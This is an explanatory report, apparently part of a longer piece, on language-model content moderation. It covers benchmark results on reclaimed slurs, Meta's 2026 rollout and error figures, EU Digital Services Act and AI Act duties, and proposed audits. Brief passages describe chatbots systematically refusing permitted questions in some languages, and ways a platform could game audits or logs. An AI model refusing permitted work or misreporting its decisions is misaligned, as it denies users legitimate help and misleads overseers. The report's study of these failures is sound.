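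The researchers measured agreement with the community's judgments on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur against women and worst on the slur against Black people, where the only score above zero was 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

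The worst system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. This is weaker evidence against WildGuard than it seems, because its developers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and the researchers had to treat its "harmful" label as if it meant "derogatory". The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which makes a reclaimed reading more likely, and neither WildGuard nor LlamaGuard 3 could be given that instruction. All the general models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

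Older software was no better. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that is being withdrawn, ranked near the bottom. Chance and Chang think this suggests that language models benefit from being able to use context. Systems built for moderation did not consistently outperform the others, and results varied more between individual systems than between the two groups.

Six of the systems could accept definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Adding these definitions brought four systems closer to the community's judgments and moved two further away. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a line stating that reclaimed language did not violate the policy. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers call this a uniform shift, which seems slightly harsh because the score fell about twice as much for reclaimed posts, as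 intended. But the lower scores for derogatory posts would also let more abuse through.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the reasons the models gave. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in the explanations, while descriptions specific to each slur mostly disappeared. A platform could therefore remove a post that complied with its rule and still give the user a fluent explanation that closely paraphrases that rule.

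Recent audits cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found that several language models were more likely to wrongly flag content related to identity. The slur test covered only English, so it doesn't show whether language models treat other languages worse.

### When a model reviews its own kind of decision

Suppose a language model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every user appeals. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, restores 900 of them. If the platform instead sends the appeals back to the same model with the same prompt, and the model repeats its decision 80 percent of the time, only 200 posts are restored. This gap can arise even if the reviewer and the model are equally accurate on ordinary posts, because the appeals consist entirely of posts the model has already misjudged.

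The 80 percent figure is invented, but some evidence suggests that models repeat themselves. Chance and Chang ran each model three times on every post, and three of the models gave essentially identical reasons every time. Running a model again is therefore a poor substitute for a second opinion, and getting the same answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Using a different company's model should help somewhat, since the models in that study often assigned different labels, though their reasons were very similar. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) relays a warning about an "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model's outlook shapes moderation worldwide. If many platforms used the same model, they could all remove the same harmless post, as can happen when a shared hash database contains a bad entry.

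Human reviewers also repeat each other's errors, as the second reviewer of the Argentine poem did. Whether a person or a model does the second review, it needs to include information that was missing from the first, such as the user's explanation or the rest of the post.

A model can also learn mistakes from people. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat those reviewers' misreadings of a dialect, as earlier classifiers did.

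### Meta's plans and test results

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for moderation once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on language models, although Meta's announcement did not call them that. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) confirms Bloomberg's report and mentions that the Board has had early, confidential access to the system.

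Language models already handled about half of Meta's review requests by June, and Wallace reports that the company aims to automate 90 percent or more of reviews for only some types of violation by the end of 2026. A Chinese summary of the same *Financial Times* report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality.

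In Meta's early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. In a broader test, one system reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

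Only the solicitation result includes a figure for mistakes, and the announcement does not define a mistake or describe the sample. Language models may also be better suited to moderating scams and solicitation than satire or slurs, because there is less dispute about what breaks the rule.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

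### What 13 percent fewer mistakes means

Meta says its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. If this is right, it is a real improvement, but the claim leaves out several facts needed to estimate wrongful removals.

It compares the systems with people, but older software already made most of Facebook's post removals, at least in the EU. The 13 percent figure therefore does not show whether a language model makes fewer mistakes than the classifier it might replace.

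The average may also hide big differences between rules. Suppose sexual solicitation accounted for 20 percent of the reviewers' mistakes, and the new system cut those by 60 percent. That alone would reduce total mistakes by 12 percent, so if the total fell by 13 percent, mistakes under all the other rules would have fallen by only about 1 percent. The 60 and 13 percent figures may come from different tests, so this only illustrates how staff could see little improvement on difficult posts while the average improved.

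It is unclear which model the claim describes. Meta gave the same two percentages in June, July and November. According to The Decoder, Meta had told staff by June that they should switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta attributed the percentages to its "latest tests". The two models might have performed equally well, or Meta might have repeated an old result.

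A company can lower its error rate and still make more mistakes if it makes more decisions. Human reviewers who get 5 percent of a million decisions wrong make 50,000 mistakes. A language model with a lower error rate can exceed that total if it makes enough decisions.

| | Human review | Language model, same volume | Language model, twice the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
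| Share that are wrong | 5% | 4.35% | 4.35% |
| Mistakes | 50,000 | 43,500 | 87,000 |

With 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision and twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74 percent, because 0.87 × 2 = 1.74. The starting error rate of 5 percent does not affect this result. An increase in volume of about 15 percent cancels the improvement, because 1 / 0.87 is about 1.15.

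There is no good evidence that Meta has doubled its decisions. If language models only take over work that people did before, the number of mistakes should fall. More decisions could also mean fewer wrongful removals, if the extra ones are checks on posts that a classifier would otherwise have removed without review. But language models make review much cheaper, and companies tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper. Meta should therefore publish the number of decisions along with the error rate.

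A system that finds more violations also removes more posts, so the number of wrongful removals can fall by less than their share of all removals. Suppose reviewers remove 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. A system that finds 10 percent more violations correctly removes 99,000 posts instead of 90,000. If the share of wrongful removals falls from 10 to 8.7 percent, a 13 percent drop, the system wrongly removes about 9,400 posts, only 6 percent fewer than the reviewers did. Most people would probably accept that result, since the system also removes 9,000 more violating posts.

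### Which mistakes came from language models

Most of Meta's well-known recent moderation mistakes are not clearly connected with its move to new AI, although critics often blame them on it.

| Case in 2026 | Meta's explanation | Known link to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bans reported by the *New York Times* | Older tools | None, according to Meta |
| LGBTQ+ accounts, restored in September | Unexplained | Unknown |
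| Lula campaign in Brazil, October | Technical errors | Unknown |
| No Kings, 17 October | Security system reacted to rapid reading | Not in judging the content |
| Angie Nixon's campaign page, 27 October | Error in its automated systems | Unknown |
| Wrongful removals described by staff | Disputes that moderation is broken | Yes, but without identified posts or numbers |

Camille Hanson's ban is probably the best-known example. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, its older tools banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about, apparently including Hanson's. This would mean the language models did not cause the bans, but it doesn't establish what rejected Hanson's appeal. The older tools were also bad enough to justify replacing. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let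 people review appeals.

The article also describes how hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot in May to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. This serious failure of an AI tool was a security breach, not a moderation decision.

In September Meta restored suspended Instagram accounts belonging to LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures. The suspensions have not been explained (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*).

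The Brazilian dispute is the most serious of the election cases. On 10 October President Lula's campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court and accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts and that automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president". A language model may well have caused the translation errors, but they are not moderation errors.

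The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about 98,000 dollars) a day. Meta blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Wallace reports that the electoral prosecutor's office rejected this explanation because the errors varied by candidate. That argument is weaker than it seems, because a technical error can easily affect one side more, as Meta's missing Hebrew classifier did, without anyone intending it. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Lula won on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

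In the No Kings suspension, an AI tool on the user's side set off Meta's security system using Anthropic's Claude, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). The tool read at roughly four times normal human speed, The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports. Nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that the company used a language model to judge the coalition's posts.

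Ten days later, a week before the election, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters, while her campaign was posting from a rally. The notice cited "account integrity" and gave her until April 2027 to appeal, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*. The page was back by the next morning. Meta blamed automation, but "account integrity" can cover many kinds of suspicious behaviour, so it is unclear from the label what sort of software made the mistake.

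Staff accounts are the most direct evidence against the language models. One insider said in June that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the new AI systems often took down posts they shouldn't. Harrison Dupré also reports their complaint that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, which made it harder to get a mistake corrected.

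The workers who criticized Meta's systems know them better than outsiders do, but they may notice failures more than successes, and some may fear for their jobs. Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone, that its tests show fewer mistakes, and that users can appeal. Both sides could be right if the model does better on the average post while the loss of staff makes the remaining mistakes harder to fix. Meta could resolve much of this disagreement by recording which tool made each wrongful decision and publishing the totals.

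### Other platforms and their suppliers

The Oversight Board writes that other technology companies are also moving towards LLM moderation, but does not name them. It is preparing guidance for the whole industry and has asked for advice on which posts to send to a model, when to involve a person, and how to test the systems. In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or how they test them.

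Companies that supply moderation models publish some details about them. LlamaGuard 3 uses a public list of 14 hazard categories, and the policy given to ShieldGemma is also public. OpenAI publishes the categories its moderation service scores, but whoever uses the service sets the score at which a post comes down. These details don't show which platform uses which model. The systems that Chance and Chang tested differed so much that whether a reclaimed slur stays up may depend more on the supplier than on the platform's written rule.

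## Applying and extending the rules to moderation by language models

The DSA already applies to moderation by language models. Article 3(t) defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", that deal with illegal content or content that breaks a service's terms. This covers platforms that use hashes, a classifier or a model that reads the rule. But the EU published the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of its duties fit language models badly.

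### What the terms must disclose

Article 14 requires every intermediary service to describe its moderation policies and tools in its terms, including "algorithmic decision-making, and human review". It does not require a platform to name the model or publish the prompt.

The prompt given to a language model may be much more detailed than the rule users can read. Human moderators also follow unpublished instructions, but a platform can change a prompt faster. Article 14(2) requires platforms to tell users about significant changes to their terms, but its wording doesn't cover an edit to the prompt alone.

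The terms should probably include any instruction that changes which posts are allowed, but not edits that only make the model follow an existing rule better. This is an inference from the purpose of Article 14, and a court might disagree. Platforms should probably not publish whole prompts, because spammers could use them to write posts that the model would miss.

Very large services must publish their terms in the official languages of every member state where they operate, but nothing stops them from prompting the model only in English. A Greek user could then comply with the Greek terms and still lose a post because the model found that it broke the rules in the English prompt.

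### Reasons that may not be the cause

A statement of reasons written by a language model may not describe what led to the decision, because the model produces both the decision and the explanation by predicting text. The statement can still look much better than "you broke our guidelines", because the model can write a paragraph about the particular post.

An explanation that gives the wrong cause for a removal leads the user to rebut the wrong point on appeal. Suppose a model removes a post because it contains the word "queer" but explains that the post attacks a group. The user will argue that there was no attack, and a reviewer who has read the same explanation may look for one. Human moderators also rationalise their decisions, however, and Article 17 may require only a ground that justifies the removal, not an account of the reasoning behind it.

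A platform can partly check whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of a removal by changing the part of the post that the explanation cites and running the model again. If the explanation cites an insult and the model still removes the post without it, the insult was not the whole cause. This check is an inference from matched-post tests of older software, and it works better for single words than for tone or irony.

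Article 17(4) requires explanations to be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that this standard has no benchmark, which leaves platforms to decide how much detail to give. They also cite research that found that explanations in the Transparency Database are often formulaic and machine-generated. Language models arguably raise the standard, since a platform that can produce a specific explanation for almost nothing will struggle to defend a stock phrase, although the specific explanation can still be wrong.

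Language models may also be unreliable at assigning rules to categories. Ranucci and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to match passages from platforms' terms with the database's categories. In a sample of 75 passages, their annotator agreed with only about 30 percent of the categories the model assigned. Some of the disagreements may not be model errors, because the annotator was one person without legal training and the categories overlap. The model was also classifying policies rather than posts. Still, a platform that lets a model fill in the category field should check a sample by hand.

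Under Article 16(6), a host that uses automated means to process a notice of illegal content must also disclose this to the person who submitted the notice when it announces its decision. If a language model rejects a report, that person should therefore learn that software was involved, though not which software.

### Error figures that mix versions

Article 15 requires error figures, and the template for reporting them has separate entries for each type of moderation system. It is unclear whether a new version of a model, or the same model with a new prompt, counts as a different system. If it doesn't, a half-yearly figure can average over versions and prompts that moderate quite differently.

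| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, January to April | 600,000 | 18,000 | 97% |
| New version, May and June | 400,000 | 48,000 | 88% |
| Reported figure | 1,000,000 | 66,000 | 93.4% |

In this invented example, the new version makes 73 percent of the mistakes, and the error rate for posts removed in June is four times the rate for posts removed in March. The reported figure does not match the error rate of either version, and the platform may be using a third version by the time it publishes the figure.

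### A person who only approves the answer

A language model can draft the whole decision on an internal complaint, including the reasons, and leave a person to click "confirm". Under privacy law, such a token check would not count as human involvement. Article 20(6) rules out solely automated decisions on complaints, but it has no test of its own for excluding token checks.

A regulator could measure how many of a model's mistakes reviewers catch without reading any posts. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 1,000 appeals, 100 of which concern wrongful removals, and reviewers change only 10 of its recommendations. They have then corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. The platform's records would include the 10 changes but not the number of wrongful rejections. To estimate the share of mistakes reviewers catch, the platform could slip copies of posts it is known to have removed wrongly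 into the appeals queue and count how many the reviewers restore.

Article 12 is less well known but may be more useful to someone who gets only automated replies. It requires all intermediary services to give users a way to contact them directly that does not rely solely on automated tools, so a support chatbot alone would not be enough.

Very large platforms must also assess risks before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, in addition to their yearly risk assessment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Handing half of all review requests to language models, as Meta has done, seems likely to require such an assessment, and a regulator could ask to see it. The firm expects the duty to be harder to meet for services whose models change often, and there is little guidance on which updates are big enough to trigger it.

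### What the ChatGPT designation covers

A separate question is whether the DSA applies to chatbots at all. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category with the same user threshold as very large platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September.

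The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", in a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. This description leaves open whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, suggests that it may not. A request for the names of local candidates would be covered, but a discussion about whom to vote for might not be. The Commission had not published the full decision when that article appeared in early September.

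OpenAI must assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could be one of those systems. This is persuasive because the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched first. The risk assessment would then cover conversations, but users would not gain any individual rights over them.

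Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries, so reading "search engine" to cover only web searches could leave out more than half of queries. They would also treat answers from the model's training as a kind of search, because such answers meet the same need. That stretches the definition a long way, since a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", and a model answering from its training doesn't search any.

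### Which duties reach a chatbot

The DSA adds duties in layers. Articles 11 to 15 bind all intermediary services, including search engines. Articles 16 to 18 bind only hosts, which store information at users' request. Articles 20 and 21, on internal complaints and dispute bodies, bind only online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' information to the public. The duties on systemic risk bind very large platforms and very large search engines. Instagram is subject to all of these layers, but ChatGPT is not subject to all of them.

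| Duty | ChatGPT search | Conversations without search | Custom versions shared publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and error indicators (Articles 14 and 15) | Yes | Only if they count as an intermediary service | Yes |
| Notices and statements of reasons (Articles 16 and 17) | Disputed | Disputed | Probably |
| Internal complaints and dispute bodies (Articles 20 and 21) | No | No | Probably |
| Risk assessment, audit and researcher access (Articles 34, 37 and 40) | Yes, from January 2027 | Perhaps, as a related system | Perhaps, as a related system |

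The entries marked "disputed" depend on whether a search engine is a host. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, because it stores users' queries to personalise results and lawmakers rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category. The storage argument is weak for ordinary search, since users want an answer and hardly care whether their query is stored. It is stronger for ChatGPT, where users return to saved conversations. The rejection could also mean that lawmakers left the question open.

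The Next Web argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability by implying that the model's answers are other people's content. This seems overstated, because the exemption in Article 6 covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". OpenAI could therefore be a host for what users type and upload without being exempt for what its model writes.

The clearest platform-like feature is the GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT for others to use. If OpenAI removes one of these, its creator probably has the same right to an explanation and an appeal as someone whose post Instagram removes. OpenAI might argue that the store is a minor feature of a larger service, and that the definition of an online platform excludes such features.

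Someone who loses a ChatGPT account over private conversations is in a much worse position. Articles 20 and 21 do not apply because the conversations never reached the public, although ChatGPT has far more EU users than many services that must offer appeals. The user could still sue for breach of contract or rely on privacy law. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that human investigators search for certain policy violations and act against the accounts involved, so account bans are a real possibility.

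A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot were part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that platforms that use language models to generate content must still meet their moderation and transparency duties.

People who report harmful answers also have little legal recourse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's EU form. Nearly all the reports went unanswered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The Act requires hosts to acknowledge notices and give their decisions only for illegal content. Advice on self-harm can be dangerous without being illegal, so OpenAI may not have broken the Act by failing to reply.

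### Whether a refusal is content moderation

A social network that deletes a news report about a bombing is plainly moderating content. If a chatbot refuses to translate the same report, whether the refusal counts as content moderation depends on what the software blocked.

Article 3(t) covers illegal or forbidden information "provided by recipients of the service". If a filter blocks a user's prompt because it seems to break the terms, there is a fair argument that the refusal counts as content moderation, since the user provided the prompt and the filter detected it and acted on it. The counterargument is that the measures listed in the definition restrict access to information or a user's ability to provide it, while the refused user still has the report and can try another prompt. The list is not exhaustive, so the first argument seems slightly better.

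If the filter instead lets the prompt through and blocks the answer, the definition does not fit, because the blocked text came from the model. The user would see the same refusal in both cases. An account ban for forbidden prompts is easier to classify because the definition expressly includes suspensions.

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call an extra layer that blocks a response "active" moderation, and training that changes the model itself "passive" moderation. They use these terms for research and accept that the law's concept of moderation does not self-evidently extend to chatbots. The distinction would still matter for measurement. The company can record each response that a separate filter blocks and later check a random sample. When a model has learned to refuse, its refusals appear only as sentences among millions of others, so someone has to find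 them before they can be counted.

Even if refusals are content moderation, users would in practice gain only the protections of Articles 14 and 15. OpenAI would have to describe its restrictions, apply them proportionately and report on errors, but users would still have no right to an internal complaint. One wrongful refusal is usually less serious than a lost post, because the user can rephrase the question or try another chatbot.

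Systematic refusals are more worrying, for example if a chatbot answers questions about gay men's health in English but not in Polish. The risk assessment is probably the best way to address these. Outsiders can also test chatbots for them more easily than they can test Facebook. Stanusch and colleagues changed "EU election" to "US election" in their prompts to see whether this triggered a refusal. They compared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages during the 2024 elections and found major inconsistencies between languages.

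Some chatbot companies already report under the Act. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* has a section on automated tools, and Anthropic filled in the Commission's template for "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service. The first place to check whether a company counts refusals is its report's definition of scope.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly, but it does little about wrongful removals. Stanusch and colleagues conclude that it does not address content moderation or freedom of expression. One of the Act's recitals supports the ChatGPT designation, though, by explaining that a chatbot that searches the web can be an online search engine.

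Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to The Next Web, the guidance focuses on dangers such as biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control over models. A company could meet these duties without measuring how often its model misclassifies reclaimed slurs as abuse, because the error rate depends on how a platform uses the model.

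Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark or disclose certain AI-generated content. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an exception to one of these duties for content that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. These rules can help readers recognise machine-written text, but they don't require a machine-written decision about a post to be correct.

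### Five possible extensions

The existing duties could achieve a lot if platforms applied them to each version of a model. Agarwal and colleagues have published versions of two of the measures below, separate figures and blind relabelling. The other three are inferences from gaps in the Act and studies of model errors, not published proposals.

Agarwal and colleagues propose calculating precision separately for each combination of model version, language, policy area and period, and they warn that comparing figures from different groups produces false findings. They also require the policy to stay fixed, so a policy change should start a new set of figures.

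If a very large platform used three versions in six months, it would need about 330,000 labels to cover every official language and policy area, instead of 110,000. At a minute each, labelling would take around 5,500 hours, or six reviewers working full-time for those six months. The obvious way to cheat is to release new versions so often that none makes enough removals to measure. Platforms should therefore be allowed to pool versions only if a common test shows that the versions produce similar decisions, and should publish the share of removals that the figures cover.

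**A fixed test after every change.** The platform keeps a set of labelled posts and retests the system on them whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes. This takes the least work of the five, since three people could label 3,000 posts in about 150 hours of combined work. It can also detect fairly small changes. Suppose the old version flags 20 of 2,000 permitted posts and the new one flags 40, with 30 newly flagged and 10 no longer flagged. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in fewer than one in 400 tests.

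A platform can game the test by tuning its prompt to the test posts. An auditor should keep part of the set secret and regularly replace some posts, which would also help the set keep up with new slang. When the rule changes, people have to relabel the affected posts. Because the posts are hand-picked, the set can show whether a new version is better or worse, but not how many real posts that version wrongly removes.

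**Blind human relabelling.** Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers judge granted appeals again without knowing the outcome. The reviewers should not see the language model's explanation either, because a fluent argument for removal could easily sway them. A platform could undermine the relabelling by giving reviewers an assistant built on the same model, or instructions that repeat the model's misreading. Using some outside reviewers would help prevent this, but they are also the main expense.

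For each removal, the platform would record the model version, the prompt, the policy text, the context supplied and the model's answer. Storage would cost very little because the platform needs to keep only one copy of each prompt. At two kilobytes per decision, ten million records would take up about 20 gigabytes, not counting the posts. Storing the posts raises privacy concerns, so the platform should delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

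This record would settle many disputes quickly. For the Argentine poem, it would have shown that the reviewer received only one of the eight images. A dishonest company could log one prompt and use another, but an auditor could catch this by running the logged prompts again and comparing the answers. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few differences would not prove that the log was false, and a platform that rents its model may lose access to the old version needed for the test. Auditors and dispute bodies need access to these records, but they need not be public.

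**A different reviewer for appeals.** Each appeal would go to a person who did not take part in the first decision, or at least to a different model supervised by a person. Using people costs the most, although Article 20(6) already requires some human involvement. A second model is cheaper, but a platform could pick one that nearly always agrees with the first. Counting disagreements would not fully solve this problem, because the second model could reject correct decisions and still miss the mistakes. A better test, for human reviewers as well as models, is to add posts known to have been wrongly removed to the appeals queue. The platform should use copies so that nobody's post stays down for the test.

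A platform that can afford only some of these measures should start with the fixed test and the record, which cost the least and make the other measures easier to check.

### A sample disclosure

The table shows what a platform could publish for one policy, language and model version. The platform is fictional and every number is invented. Successful appeals alone prove an error rate of only about 2.1 percent, which is too low to show that the platform missed its target. The random sample shows that it did, and implies that nearly 3,000 wrongly removed posts are still down.

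| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and language | Hate speech, rule version 7; posts in Polish |
| Model and prompt | Model version 3.2, prompt version 12; neither changed during the period |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Context the model received | Text, images, caption and up to five earlier posts in the thread |
| Posts checked | 4,000,000 |
| Posts removed without human review | 50,000, all open to appeal |
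| Precision target | 97%, published on 15 December 2025 |
| Random sample of removals | 460 posts, of which 37 were wrongly removed |
| Estimated precision | 92%, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way |
| Estimated wrongful removals | About 4,000 |
| Labellers | Three Polish speakers, one from outside the company; none saw the model's decision or explanation; all three agreed on 84% of posts |
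| Fixed test, 2,000 difficult but permitted posts | 40 wrongly flagged; previous version, 20 |
| Fixed test, 1,000 posts that break the rule | 880 caught; previous version, 850 |
| Appeals decided by 31 July 2026 | 6,400, of which 1,100 succeeded; users can still appeal removals made since February |
| Granted appeals checked again | 200, of which 6 should have failed |
| Who decides appeals | A person who has not seen the model's explanation |
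| Known mistakes slipped into the appeals queue | 100, of which reviewers restored 78 |
| Target met? | No |
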